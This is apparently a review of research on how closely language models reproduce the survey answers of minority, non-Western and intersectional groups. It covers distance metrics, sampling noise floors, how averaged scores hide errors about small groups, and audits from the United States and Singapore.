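# How well language models simulate minority, non-Western and intersectional identities

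## What persona fidelity is and how it is measured

Persona fidelity is how closely a large language model's answers match those of real people with the characteristics it was told to adopt. Researchers and companies use these models to imitate survey respondents. They write a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a person with stated characteristics, and collect the answers into a silicon sample, which takes the place of a sample of people. Toluna, Ipsos and Qualtrics already market synthetic respondents of this kind, as Cummins (2025) notes in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*.

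A single wave, or round, of a major US survey panel contains roughly thirty Black Republicans, according to *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026). If fifteen of the thirty agree with a statement, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points in each direction, compared with 1.4 points for all 10,091 respondents in a May 2026 wave (Pew Research Center, 2026). Recruiting more Black Republicans is slow and expensive, while a model can simulate a thousand cheaply, so simulation is most tempting for the groups with the least human data. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites proposals to use models for studying small minorities, elites and other hard-to-reach groups.

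The thousand simulated answers would have a nominal margin of error of about three percentage points, but that margin measures only how consistently the model answers. The only way to check whether it answers as Black Republicans do is to compare its answers with those of the thirty real people.

### From a prompt to a distribution

A short persona prompt might read: "You are a 52-year-old Black woman from Georgia. You vote Republican and go to church every week. How much do you worry about paying your bills? A: a lot. B: a little. C: not at all." Some researchers ask the model to simulate a group instead of a person. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) gives the example "Please simulate an answer from a group of Democrats". Others ask the model to act as an expert who predicts the answer.

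One reply is not enough, because people who fit the same description disagree. Researchers want the response distribution, which is the share of the group that chooses each option, and they usually get it in one of two ways. In repeated sampling, they send the prompt many times with the model's built-in randomness switched on and count the replies. The other method uses the probabilities that the model computes for every possible next word or word fragment before it writes anything. Researchers take the probabilities for the answer letters, such as A, B and C, and rescale them to sum to one.

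The two methods are more similar than they look. If the model replies with only a letter and nobody has adjusted its randomness, the counts from repeated sampling converge on the letter probabilities and so share their distortions. The methods give different results when the model writes a sentence or reasons before it chooses.

Those distortions can be large. Meister and colleagues told models the bias of a coin and asked for a flip. The models' probabilities for heads and tails were far from the stated bias. When the same models wrote out thirty flips or stated the percentages, they came much closer. On real survey questions, the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to the answer letters were off by 0.55 on average, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. Its stated percentages were off by 0.23. Giving every option an equal share was off by 0.36. Training with human feedback,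 in which developers reward a model for answers that people rate highly, is probably part of the cause, since earlier work had found that it concentrates probability on a few options.

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the pattern on a larger scale, using 32 million simulated answers from ten openly available models to four political surveys in the United States and Germany. Letter probabilities and their close variants often did worst. Stated percentages matched group distributions well on all four surveys, and letting models reason at length first did not reliably help. So a poor score in a study that relied on letter probabilities may reflect the method of extracting answers as much as the model.

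### Algorithmic fidelity, 2023

The current form of the method dates from *Out of One, Many* (2023), in which Argyle, Busby and colleagues tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. They proposed that a model contains many biases, one for each kind of person whose writing it was trained on, and that the right description of a person can elicit the matching bias. Most earlier discussion had treated a model's bias as a single slant. They named this property algorithmic fidelity and defined it as the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social contexts in a model mirror those in a range of human subpopulations. To have algorithmic fidelity, a model must write text that readers cannot tell from human text and from which they can infer the persona's traits. Its replies must also follow naturally from the persona and reproduce the statistical patterns of human data.

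"Out of One, Many: Using Language Models to Simulate Human Samples" reports three studies on US politics. In the first, GPT-3 listed four words to describe each party, as human respondents had done. Evaluators judged 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of GPT-3's to be human. The second used the 2012, 2016 and 2020 rounds of the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters. For each respondent, the researchers wrote a first-person backstory of up to ten facts, such as race, age, ideology and party, and had GPT-3 complete a sentence about that person's vote. In 2016, GPT-3 gave Trump 43.2 percent of the two-party vote, against 47.7 percent in the survey. The correlation between simulated and reported votes was 0.90 or higher in all three years. In the third study, GPT-3 was given eleven survey answers and asked for a twelfth, and the associations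 between questions in the simulated data largely matched those in the human data.

The vote results look less general when broken down by subgroup. The backstories already stated each person's party, which may explain much of the agreement, since the correlation was nearly perfect for strong partisans but only 0.02 for pure independents in 2020. GPT-3 named the right candidate for Black respondents 94 to 97 percent of the time, more often than for white respondents. But Black Americans vote Democratic by such large margins that always naming the Democrat would also score very high, so we can learn almost nothing about Black Republicans from this figure.

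The underlying assumption fits in one line. Write *V* for the vote and *B* for the backstory:

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B), summed over all backstories.

GPT-3's own P(B), the mix of people in its training text, leans towards those who write online. Argyle and colleagues replaced it with the mix in a nationally representative survey, a correction they called silicon sampling. This correction works only if P(V | B) is right for each kind of person included. They wrote about studying combinations such as Black immigrants and female Republicans, but their table of subgroup results covers only one trait at a time. They acknowledged that anyone using the method must first examine the model's fidelity for the topic and groups of interest.

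Later work has made that condition look harder to meet. Cummins reran the third study in 66 defensible configurations, and the correlation between the human and simulated patterns of association ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. Hullman and colleagues argue that validating a model where human data exist does not guarantee against systematic error where they don't. They cite a check on 156 published experiments in which models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that had not been significant in people. Simulation would be most useful for small groups, but they also have the fewest real answers to validate it against.

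### Individuals, groups and the differences between groups

"Fidelity" can mean how closely a simulation matches one person's answer, a group's response distribution or the differences between groups. A simulation can match one of these well and another poorly.

Matching individuals is the strictest standard, and it is the relevant one for a digital twin, a simulation of one particular person built from that person's own answers or interview. A few demographic facts are not enough to meet it fully. Ahnert and colleagues found that the hardest cases in the 2016 election survey included a strong Democrat in California who reported voting for Trump and an extremely conservative strong Republican in Texas who reported voting for Clinton. No one could reasonably predict either vote from a persona prompt. They therefore judged the models against a realistic ceiling, the accuracy of a conventional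 statistical model that they had trained on the survey itself.

Matching a group's response distribution is less demanding than predicting each person's answer, and it is also a different requirement. The simulation should include about the right number of Republicans who voted for Clinton, but it need not identify which ones they were. A model that predicted a Trump vote for every Republican would be right about most individuals but would leave out those who voted differently.

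The most common measure here is total variation distance, the share of respondents who would have to change their answers for one distribution to match another. Rennard and Xypolopoulos illustrate it with a Pew question on worry about paying bills.

| | A lot | A little | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US adults | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Earning $100,000 or more | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Absolute difference | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.19 |

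The differences add up to 0.44. Each person who changes their answer is counted twice in that sum, once in the option they leave and once in the option they join, so the share who would have to change is half of it, or 0.22. This means 22 percent of high earners would have to change their answers to match the country as a whole.

Total variation ignores the order of the options. Earth mover's distance, also called Wasserstein distance, measures the least effort needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting both how many people move and how far. In the table it is 0.41 of a step per person. If the 22 percent missing from "a lot" had all landed on "a little", earth mover's distance would fall to 0.22, while total variation would stay at 0.22. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two. It is zero when the distributions are identical and reaches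 a fixed maximum when they have no option in common. Even a perfect simulation would show some error on any of these measures, because the human benchmark comes from a finite sample. This error is called the noise floor.

A model can get a good distance score without reproducing the differences between groups that much social research studies. In the surveys that Rennard and Xypolopoulos used, the average distance between a group and the whole population was 0.04 for gender and 0.09 for religion. A model that ignored the persona and always returned the true national figures would therefore come close to most groups on most questions while showing no difference between groups.

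One way to measure persona fidelity is to subtract the population's distribution of answers from the group's, once for people and once for the model, and compare the two shifts. On a question about bills, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, shifted high earners' answers in the right direction, but by 0.55 instead of 0.22. On a question about job worries, the model flattened the difference between groups, meaning it showed less difference than exists. Real Hispanic respondents differed from the population by 0.23, but the model's Hispanic respondents did not differ from its average Americans at all.

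In another experiment, Cummins simulated 85 people on two psychological scales in 252 configurations and scored each configuration on how well it ranked the people, matched the distributions and recovered the correlation between the scales. Configurations that did well on one criterion often did badly on another, and those that ranked people better even tended to get the correlation more wrong. The human correlation was 0.26, while the simulated ones ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. Some of that spread means little because the sample was so small. Random halves of the human sample differed from each other about as much as the typical configuration differed from a half.

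### The surveys that serve as benchmarks

Most US studies of persona fidelity compare models with the American Trends Panel, which Pew Research Center created in 2014. Pew's *The American Trends Panel* describes it as roughly 10,000 adults, selected at random from across the country, who regularly take surveys in English or Spanish. Its respondents are a better benchmark than volunteers on a website, but Pew puts the cumulative response rate of the May 2026 wave at 3 percent, after counting everyone who declined to join or later dropped out. When a group would have too few respondents, pollsters can interview more of its members and then weight them down to their true share of the population, though they can't do this for every combination of traits. In another 2026 survey, on deportations, Pew Research Center (2026) did this for Asian adults and for Black Protestants who attend church monthly,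 among others.

To compare countries, researchers use the World Values Survey, which has asked about beliefs and values in waves since 1981 and includes countries on every inhabited continent. Meister and colleagues used it through GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset that combines its questions with those from Pew's international surveys. The European Social Survey, which has run every two years since 2002, is useful for comparisons within Europe but does not cover Africa or South Asia.

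### Which groups are in question

A minority here is a group that is small within the population under study. An intersectional group consists of people who share two or more stated identities, such as Black Republicans. A cell is the set of survey respondents who share one exact combination of traits. Cells shrink quickly as traits are added, and Rennard and Xypolopoulos accepted any with at least 20 people. They add that the percentage of people who choose each answer to a closed question does not capture intersectionality in its original sense, which concerns the experience and social position of people who belong to several groups at once.

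WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, and describes the populations that dominate psychological research and online text. The Global South is a loose name for the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Latin America, Asia and the Pacific. "Non-Western" is a wider term because it also includes rich countries such as Japan, which is not usually counted in the Global South.

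A group's share of a country's population can differ widely from its share of a model's training text. Jewish Americans make up around 2 percent of US adults, so a typical survey wave contains few of them, yet a great deal of English text is by or about them. Speakers of Hausa number in the tens of millions and are the majority across much of northern Nigeria, but written Hausa is a tiny part of the web. A model may therefore have plenty of text about a group like Jewish Americans, while surveys have too few respondents from that group to check the simulation. Where a group is large but has little text, a good survey can reveal a bad simulation. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) offers a recent example, in which silicon samples made with OpenAI's GPT 5.4 for an understudied national population still diverged meaningfully from the human ones, though the study cannot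 isolate text scarcity as the cause.

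## How an overall accuracy score hides errors about small groups

Studies of persona fidelity often report a single score averaged over all respondents or all groups. That score can be good even when the results for small groups are bad. A simulation of a small group can also look worse than it is, because data from few respondents are noisy.

### Weighting by population share

Imagine a population of three groups that make up 90, 8 and 2 percent of it. A model simulates them with errors of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30, measured as total variation distance. If each group counts in proportion to its size, the average error is

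0.90 × 0.05 + 0.08 × 0.15 + 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.063.

The average error is 0.167 if each group counts equally. The weighted average is the right estimate of the model's error for a person picked at random. Neither average is suitable for studying the smallest group, where the error is 0.30.

The choice matters most when developers use the score to decide what to improve. Cutting the majority's error from 0.05 to 0.04 lowers the weighted average by 0.009, while eliminating the smallest group's error lowers it by only 0.006. A developer trying to lower the weighted average therefore gains more from a small improvement for the majority than from simulating the smallest group perfectly.

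Weighting makes little difference if errors are about the same size in large and small groups. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) scored a set of simulations on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Median accuracy was 0.832 when all groups counted equally and 0.833 when each group counted by its number of respondents. But their groups averaged only 39 members, with a minimum of 20, so this is a weak test of what happens when one group is 45 times the size of another. Equal weighting also has a drawback, because it gives the least reliable measurements as much influence as the most reliable ones.

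### Errors that cancel

Some studies compare only the pooled total of the simulated answers with the survey's total, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose a model overstates support for a policy by 1 point among 90 percent of the population and understates it by 9 points among the other 10 percent. The two errors contribute +0.9 and −0.9 points to the total, so the total is exactly right. If both groups really support the policy equally, the simulated answers show a false ten-point gap between them.

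*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found that language models closely matched overall survey results but badly distorted the groups within them. The study compared simulated answers from four Anthropic and Meta models with real answers from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. When asked for a probability for each answer, the models produced pooled distributions very close to the real ones, with Jensen-Shannon divergences between 0.011 and 0.023. But the same models greatly exaggerated how closely people's opinions follow their politics. Political views explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in confidence in banks among real respondents, but as much as 67 percent in the simulated answers. For attitudes to gender roles, the figures were about 10 percent and 60 to 69 percent.

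Chen and colleagues also checked whether their sample had the wrong mix of people. When they weighted each simulated group to its share of the population, the divergence for Claude Haiku 4.5 rose only from 0.0108 to 0.0109. This rules out the sample's mix as a problem with the total, but it can't reveal errors that cancel out between groups, because the groups are still pooled.

Their most extreme figures are more convincing than their typical ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, under the same request for probabilities, the median excess in variation explained was 10 percentage points. Each question had only about 100 simulated respondents, and in a sample that small, any grouping will appear to explain some of the variation by chance. With seven political categories, random answers would give a figure of about 6 percent. The human figures came from thousands of people, so chance barely inflates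 them. Chance may therefore account for part of the typical excess, and perhaps part of the finding that models widened gaps between groups two- to fourfold, but it cannot explain the difference between 1.5 percent and 67 percent.

### Differences assigned to the wrong groups

A model can also produce about the right amount of disagreement in a population but attribute it to the wrong people. Da Silva and colleagues designed their Population Fidelity framework to detect this. The framework divides earth mover's distance by the number of steps between the lowest and highest answer, so that the result lies between 0 and 1, and uses these distances to calculate three scores for each survey question.

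- Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between each simulated group and the real group.
- Adaptability compares the amount of variation between groups. The researchers take the median distance between pairs of simulated groups and divide it by the median distance between pairs of real groups. A ratio of 1 is ideal. Ratios above 1 are inverted, so producing twice the real variation and producing half of it both score 0.5.
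- Structure is the rank correlation between the two lists of pairwise distances. It is high if the pairs of groups that are far apart in the survey are also far apart in the simulation. Negative correlations count as zero.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the three (the cube root of their product). If any of them is zero, the overall score is zero, even if accuracy is high.

Da Silva and colleagues illustrate the scores with three groups of equal size, A, B and C, whose average opinions are 4, 5 and 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. They build three simulations that all reproduce the pooled distribution exactly.

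| | Distance A–B | Distance A–C | Distance B–C | Accuracy | Adaptability | Structure | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | | | | |
| All groups identical | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Differences exaggerated | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.82 |
| B and C swapped | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy is 0.93 whether the simulation shows no group differences, exaggerates them, or gives group B's opinions to group C, so the score can't be used to tell these errors apart.

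The overall score also has a weakness, because structure depends only on how far apart groups are, not on which side each is on. If the simulation swapped A and C instead of B and C, every pairwise distance would still be correct. Accuracy would fall to 0.87, but adaptability and structure would both be 1, and the overall score would be 0.95. A simulation that confused the two most opposed groups would therefore score higher than one that only exaggerated their differences.

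The researchers applied the framework to World Values Survey questions on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and social trust. They reused the data and prompts from a 2025 study in which Boelaert and colleagues diagnosed "machine bias", a pattern of errors specific to each model and topic. The data cover five countries and three survey waves, with respondents divided into as many as 687 groups by sex, age, education, employment and marital status. The researchers tested six open models with about 2 to 31 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and included the older Mixtral-8x7B for reference. For most models, they collected both the probability of each answer letter and sampled answers.

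This gave 164 combinations of model version, question and elicitation method. The median accuracy score was about 0.83, but the median structure score was only about 0.06, and structure was the lowest of the three scores in 159 combinations. More than half of the 164 combinations used versions fine-tuned on German or Mexican survey answers, but this fine-tuning did not raise the overall score on average.

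In 43 of the 52 combinations that used newer models as released, the simulated groups differed less than real groups do, including in every combination on happiness and political ideology. In the other nine, the simulated groups differed more. Only one of those nine had a structure correlation above 0.1, so the extra variation almost never fell between the right groups.

To put the accuracy of 0.83 in context, da Silva and colleagues compared the models with a prediction that used no demographic information and gave every group the average answer distribution across all groups in the survey. This prediction had an accuracy of 0.85 to 0.92, depending on the question, and matched or beat the models in 157 of the 164 combinations. In the median combination, the model's error was 56 percent larger than the prediction's. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the survey average comes from the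 same data that the models had to predict, but it confirms that high accuracy is not evidence that a model can predict how groups differ. The study does not measure how accurately models simulate ethnic or religious minorities, because it did not define groups by ethnicity or religion.

### Groups missing from the score

Researchers usually set a minimum number of respondents per cell, such as 10, 20 or 30, because smaller cells give unreliable benchmarks. This excludes the smallest groups, so the score doesn't show how well the model simulates them. In a survey of 1,000 people, these minimums exclude groups that make up less than 1, 2 and 3 percent of the sample, respectively. Even in a larger survey, cells can still be too small when researchers combine characteristics. Among 10,000 respondents, a 2 percent minority has about 200 members. Dividing them by sex and four age bands leaves an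 average of 25 per cell, which is enough for a minimum of 20 but not 30.

Benchmarks can also exclude whole surveys. *SimBench* (2025) combines 20 datasets of human behaviour and opinion. Its test for specific groups uses only five large surveys, because only those had enough participants to give reliable results for even one characteristic, such as being aged 30 to 49. The test also keeps only questions on which groups differ significantly. This is reasonable for testing whether a model can reproduce differences, but it leaves out questions on which a model might produce a difference that does not exist.

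Some researchers merge small groups instead of dropping them. In the data that da Silva and colleagues used, rare profiles had been combined until each group reached 20 people, and the prompt omitted any characteristic that the merged group did not share. Merging keeps everyone in the overall score, but accuracy is not measured separately for each rare profile.

Invalid replies can also remove groups from an evaluation. When Chen and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, for probabilities on World Values Survey questions, 85 percent of its replies were invalid. They could calculate their measure of exaggerated group differences for only one combination of question and demographic characteristic, compared with 30 for the larger Llama-3.3-70B. If invalid replies are more common for some personas than others, the valid ones misrepresent the full set of personas.

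### Small samples make a simulation look worse

Lowering the minimum cell size brings more groups into the score, but it introduces the opposite error. Suppose that exactly half of a group would answer yes to a question, and that a model predicts exactly half. A random sample of the group will usually contain slightly more or slightly fewer yes answers than that. For a sample of *n* people, the standard deviation of the share who say yes is

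√(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*),

which is 0.091 for 30 people. Sampling errors roughly follow a bell curve, and the average distance from the centre of a bell curve is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations. On a yes/no question, total variation distance is just the difference between the two yes shares. The noise floor is therefore 0.8 × 0.091, or about 0.073. For 3,000 people it is 0.0073.

A model that is perfect for both groups will appear ten times worse for the group with 30 respondents. Averaging over a hundred questions makes the measured error steadier but does not lower it, because total variation distance is never negative, so the errors cannot cancel.

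Rennard and Xypolopoulos give a formula that works for any number of answer options. If *pᵢ* is the true share of the group that chooses option *i*, the expected error of a perfect simulation is approximately

½ × √(2 / (π*n*)) × Σ √(*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)).

With four equally popular options, the floor on expected error is about 0.15 for 20 respondents and 0.07 for 100. The floor is lower for a one-sided question. If 95 percent of a group agrees, it is only about 0.03 with 30 respondents. The floor therefore differs between questions as well as between groups.

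Researchers can also measure the noise floor directly by randomly splitting a group's respondents into two halves and calculating the distance between the halves' answers. Both halves come from the same group, so any distance between them is sampling noise. On average, this distance is twice the noise floor for the full group. Halving the number of people increases the noise by a factor of √2, and comparing two noisy halves, rather than one noisy sample and a perfect simulation, increases it by another √2. In the yes/no example, two halves of 15 people would differ by about 0.146 on average, which gives a noise floor of about 0.073. Averaging over many random splits makes the estimate more stable.

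Rennard and Xypolopoulos checked the formula on their Pew data by splitting cells with at least 40 respondents into halves of at least 20. The measured distances between halves were only 1 to 2 percent larger than the formula predicts. For smaller cells, they tested the formula with computer simulations. After they corrected for noise, rare combinations of identities no longer seemed especially hard to simulate.

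Subtracting the noise floor from the observed error, a common correction, can remove too much. Suppose the model is wrong by 0.20 for the group of 30. Sampling noise sometimes makes that error look larger and sometimes smaller, so the average observed error is still about 0.20. Subtracting 0.073 would leave about 0.13, well below the true error. Rennard and Xypolopoulos acknowledge this problem. Squared errors avoid it because the average observed squared error equals the true squared error plus the sampling variance. In this example, subtracting the variance of 0.008 from the average squared error of 0.048 gives the true value of 0.040. Another option is to draw 30 people at random from the larger group, score the model against them, and repeat. Both groups then have equally small samples, so any remaining difference in error is more likely to be real.

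### Noise in the differences between groups

Sampling noise is a bigger problem for differences between groups than for averages, because each difference combines the noise of two samples and is often small. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) randomly split the respondents to a 2026 survey in half 1,000 times and compared how the two halves ranked the questions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98 when questions were ranked by average answer, but only 0.35 when they were ranked by the size of the gap between ideological groups. One of the fine-tuned models had a correlation of 0.47 with half of the sample on those gaps, which is higher than the correlation between the two human halves.

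A standard formula, √(2*r* / (1 + *r*)), converts the correlation between halves, *r*, into the highest correlation that a noise-free prediction could be expected to reach with the full sample. This ceiling is more than 0.99 for the average answers and about 0.72 for the ideological gaps.

Sampling noise also makes groups look more different from each other than they are. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) estimates that about a fifth of the variation between societies in its survey averages was noise. To remove it, the study split each society's respondents in two and kept only the variation that appeared in both halves. Without such a correction, a model may seem to understate differences between groups when those differences are partly noise.

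Da Silva and colleagues did not set such a ceiling for structure, and sampling noise may explain part of the low scores. On the happiness question, the median distance between two real groups was 0.115. If answers split 30, 50, 15 and 5 percent across the four options, two random samples of 39 people from the same population would differ by about 0.065 by chance. A model's letter probabilities contain no sampling noise, so even a perfect model would appear to produce too little variation between groups. Noise would also change which groups look most alike, which would lower the highest structure score a model could reach.

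It cannot explain every low score, though. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.73 overall on religious attendance, which is possible only if its structure score was at least 0.38. Several other models scored zero overall on the same question, so they missed group differences that were clear enough in the survey for another model to recover.

### What an audit should report

An audit should report results for each group before any average. These should include the number of human respondents, the size of the model's error and the noise floor for a sample of that size. The audit should also give the direction of the error on each question, because absolute values alone don't show whether errors cancel out. If it then averages across groups, it should report one average weighted by population and one that weights groups equally, along with the worst result for any group.

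Simulations need separate accuracy scores for the whole population, for each group and for individuals. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) checked response distributions, relationships between variables and individual answers within each demographic group. It found that simulations worked less well for some identity groups than for others.

Each score should also be compared with a simple baseline. One baseline predicts the national answer for every group. Another is a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same characteristics. Chen and colleagues built such a table from respondents they had set aside. On the General Social Survey, it predicted 59 percent of individual answers correctly, and the best model only matched it. On the World Values Survey, the table predicted about 39 percent correctly, and the models 17 to 28 percent.

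An audit of differences between groups can compare one human sample with another and report the result beside the model's. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) does this for the gap between Democrats and Republicans. Across its comparisons, the gap in one human sample was 0.98 to 1.09 times the gap in another. A model gap 1.05 times the human one is therefore within the range of sampling variation, but a gap 1.5 times the human one is outside it.

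The audit should list every group it dropped or merged, with its share of the population, and give the rate of invalid replies for each persona. It should mark groups below the minimum size as untested. Even a group that passes may have too few respondents for the audit to detect moderate errors.

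## Ethnic and religious minorities in surveys of one country

Researchers can compare ethnic and religious groups within one country using a single survey, in which everyone answered the same questions at about the same time. Audits based on such surveys have found that models simulate several minorities less accurately, including Black Americans and Malay Singaporeans. But models simulated some very small groups relatively well and some large groups badly, so a group's share of the population cannot fully explain these differences.

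### Early audits in the United States

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of nine OpenAI and AI21 Labs models with those of 60 demographic groups on 1,498 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel. It took the models' answers from the probabilities they gave each answer letter, and used earth mover's distance to score how closely these matched each group's answers.

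The first tests used no persona prompts, to find out whose opinions the models' default answers resembled. Training with human feedback moved the answers closer to the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans. One of the models trained this way, text-davinci-003, gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 percent. All nine models represented Mormons, widowed people and people over 65 poorly, so the problem was not confined to small US minorities such as Mormons.

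The researchers then added a persona in one of three ways: as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a short self-description, or as an instruction to pretend to belong to the group. Most models' answers moved closer to those of the group they were told to imitate, but the gains were modest and resolved none of the problems in the default answers.

Rankings based on default answers need some caution. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2024) tested 43 models on the American Community Survey, a large questionnaire run by the US Census Bureau. The models' answers depended heavily on the order and labels of the options, and the models favoured whichever option was labelled "A". When the order was randomised, they chose almost evenly among the options. A model that does this will look closest to groups whose answers are evenly spread, whatever it has learned about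 them. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the options in different orders and got similar results, which guards against the preference for "A" but not against the false resemblance that evenly spread answers can create.

In *Can Large Language Models Capture Public Opinion about Global Warming?*, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 simulated respondents better when the prompt included other relevant facts about them as well as demographics. Even so, the models tended to underestimate how much Black Americans worry about global warming.

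### Predicting a group's commonest answer in Singapore

The most detailed recent audit covers Singapore, which has a Chinese majority, Malay and Indian minorities, and no majority religion. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the answers of 2,012 Singaporeans to 214 World Values Survey questions. They grouped respondents by sex, age, ethnicity and religion, singly and in pairs, and kept the 98 groups with at least 30 members.

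The persona prompt told the model to answer as "a typical Singaporean" with the stated characteristics, such as Chinese and Buddhist. The model replied with one number, which counted as correct if it matched the group's most common answer. Matching one answer is easier than matching the full distribution of responses, but this scoring gives no credit for near misses. If the most common answer on a ten-point scale is 6, answers of 5 and 10 are equally wrong.

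Tan and colleagues report their main results for 48 groups, which combine age with ethnicity, age with religion, or ethnicity with religion. GPT-4.1 correctly predicted 57.4 percent of the most common answers, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini predicted 49.0 percent. Seven open models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters averaged 45.0 percent before the researchers fine-tuned them on Singaporean answers. SEA-LION-v3-8B, a model built for Southeast Asia, scored highest of the seven at 53.0 percent. Tan and colleagues suggest that regional training helped it, but Sailor2-8B, another model built for the region, scored lowest at 35.6 percent.

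Some of these errors may have little to do with minorities. To measure how much the groups disagree on a question, the researchers calculated

−Σ *p(m)* log₂ *p(m)* / log₂ min(*S*, *C*),

where *p(m)* is the share of groups whose commonest answer is *m*, *S* is the number of groups and *C* is the number of answer options. The score is 0 if every group has the same commonest answer and 1 if the groups divide as evenly as they can. It averaged 0.318 for questions on religious values, 0.084 for questions on trust and social ties, and 0.187 overall. On 49 of the 214 questions, all groups had the same commonest answer.

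The study has no baseline that gives every group the national answer, so we can't tell how much of GPT-4.1's 42.6 percent error rate comes from misjudging particular groups and how much from misjudging Singaporeans in general.

Averaged across the seven open models, accuracy was lowest for Malays aged 35 to 44, at 0.381, among the 48 groups. It was 0.489 for Chinese Singaporeans aged 16 to 24, a difference equivalent to about 23 of the 214 questions.

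Stronger models still showed such gaps. Across Tan and colleagues' three pairings, GPT-4.1's accuracy was on average 19 percent lower for the worst group than for the best, compared with 24 percent for the open models. More recently, *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* tested GPT 5.4 on the same 2,012 respondents, using 27 questions about immigration and ethics. The model reproduced average opinions moderately well but understated how much Singaporeans disagree with one another.

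### Group size and the Singapore scores

Among the groups defined by ethnicity and religion, accuracy does not rise with a group's share of the population, as it should if models simulated minorities badly because they are minorities.

| Group | Respondents | Accuracy of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, other religion | 149 | 0.43 |
| Malay Muslim | 227 | 0.44 |
| Indian Hindu | 109 | 0.44 |
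| Chinese Buddhist | 517 | 0.44 |
| Indian Muslim | 36 | 0.46 |
| Chinese Catholic | 95 | 0.47 |
| Chinese, no religion | 450 | 0.49 |
| Chinese Protestant | 327 | 0.49 |

Group size and accuracy are only weakly related across the eight groups, with a rank correlation of 0.17. Chinese Buddhists are the largest group in the table, but their score of 0.444 is almost the same as the 0.440 for Malay Muslims. Indian Muslims, the smallest group, have a higher score than both. The highest score among all 48 groups, 0.509, is for Protestants aged 16 to 24, of whom the survey had only 33.

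Among the 13 groups defined by age and ethnicity, the correlation is higher, at 0.54, largely because all the big groups are Chinese. Within the Chinese population, the youngest age group is the smallest, with 113 respondents, and has the highest accuracy.

Tan and colleagues conclude that the models favour young, male, Chinese and Christian personas, and they attribute this to the mix of people and cultures in the training text. Their tables support this most clearly for youth and Christianity. When the prompt included only religion, Protestants scored 0.507 and Buddhists 0.434. Men scored only slightly higher than women, at 0.448 against 0.445. When the prompt included only ethnicity, South Asians scored 0.446, slightly above the Chinese at 0.441, while Malays scored 0.411.

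The order of South Asians and Chinese also depends on the measure. Tan and colleagues calculated the average distance between the predicted and most common answers, as a fraction of the scale. This error was 0.279 for the Chinese, 0.288 for South Asians and 0.307 for Malays. The Malay disadvantage is the more secure finding because it appears on both measures.

Part of the accuracy gap between Malays and Chinese may come from the wording of the prompt. Of the 236 Malays in the survey, 227 were Muslim, so "Malay" and "Malay Muslim" describe nearly the same people. But accuracy was 0.411 with the first label and 0.440 with the second, a difference about as large as the gap between Malays and Chinese.

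### Sampling noise in the commonest answer

Small samples can also make this kind of scoring inaccurate. If a survey has few respondents from a group, their most common answer may not be the most common in the group as a whole, and a model that correctly predicts the group's answer would be marked wrong.

Tan and colleagues checked for this by measuring how far each group's most common answer led its second most common. Across 22,837 group-question pairs, the rank correlation between this lead and group size was −0.007. They concluded that small samples do not explain the disagreement between groups.

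The check is weaker than it appears, because the same lead is less reliable in a smaller sample. Suppose that 40 percent of a group favour one answer and 30 percent another. In a random sample of *n* people, the standard deviation of the lead is

√((0.40 + 0.30 − 0.10²) / *n*),

or about 0.037 for 500 people and 0.13 for 40. The wrong answer would come out ahead less than 1 percent of the time in the larger sample, but around a fifth of the time in the smaller one. Chance also tends to exaggerate the lead of whichever answer comes first, especially in small samples. An average lead of the same size in small and large groups is therefore compatible with much less stable answers in the small ones.

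Some of the results look unstable. The most common answer about attendance at religious services was "once a week" among men aged 16 to 24 and "never" among men aged 25 to 34. The two groups may differ that much, or both answers may be popular in both groups, so that a few respondents could decide which one comes first.

Noise of this kind could explain some of the low scores of the Malay age groups, which had 37 to 56 members each, compared with 113 to 307 in the Chinese age groups. It cannot explain why Malays as a whole scored below South Asians, who had fewer respondents, why Chinese Buddhists scored low despite having the largest of the 48 samples, or why young Protestants scored high.

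### US respondents with and without a persona prompt

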